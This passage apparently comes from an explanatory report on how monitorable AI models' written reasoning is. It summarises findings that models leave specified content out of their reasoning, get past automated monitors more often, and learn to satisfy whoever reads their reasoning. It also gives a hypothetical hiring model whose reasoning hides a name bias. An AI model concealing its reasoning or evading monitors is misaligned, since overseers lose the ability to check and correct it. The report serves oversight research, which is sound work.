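OpenAI also measured how well models control their reasoning, for example by leaving out something they have been told not to write. This matters because a model without such control couldn't easily keep a decisive estimate out of its reasoning, even if it had an incentive to. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control, and that it declined with more training after the first stage and with longer reasoning. By November, it was reporting that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other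 models can increase control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had strong control when Google released it, but nobody knew because the test didn't exist yet.

AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models explicitly what to leave out, so the test measures their ability to do this, not how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI calls both silent reasoning and control imperfect proxies for how informative written reasoning is, but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

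AISI had warned of this in May, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how auditors might lose the ability to check AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, some of the properties auditors depend on were weakening faster than the institute had expected. Recent models could also get past automated monitors more often. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that no other method can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

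Developers have some influence over the trend. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so a company could choose a smaller model that writes more over a larger one that writes less, and pay for the extra text. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude wrote more when its reasoning didn't mention a hint it had used, but the two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues compared answers from one model at one setting, where extra length may only mean that the model took more words to argue for a wrong answer.

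A developer could also train for informative reasoning directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output, measured as the mutual information between the two. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it avoids the problem Google had, where a model learns to satisfy whoever reads its reasoning. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case through training against a monitor, and it helped in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

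These results are promising, but reasoning can predict an output without stating its cause. If a hiring model writes "strong experience, so interview" every time a candidate's name has swayed it towards an interview, its reasoning predicts its decisions perfectly and earns the full reward. To test whether the method reduces such omissions, researchers could give the model Karvonen and Marks's paired CVs before and after the training, and count how often it mentions the name in cases where changing the name changes the decision.
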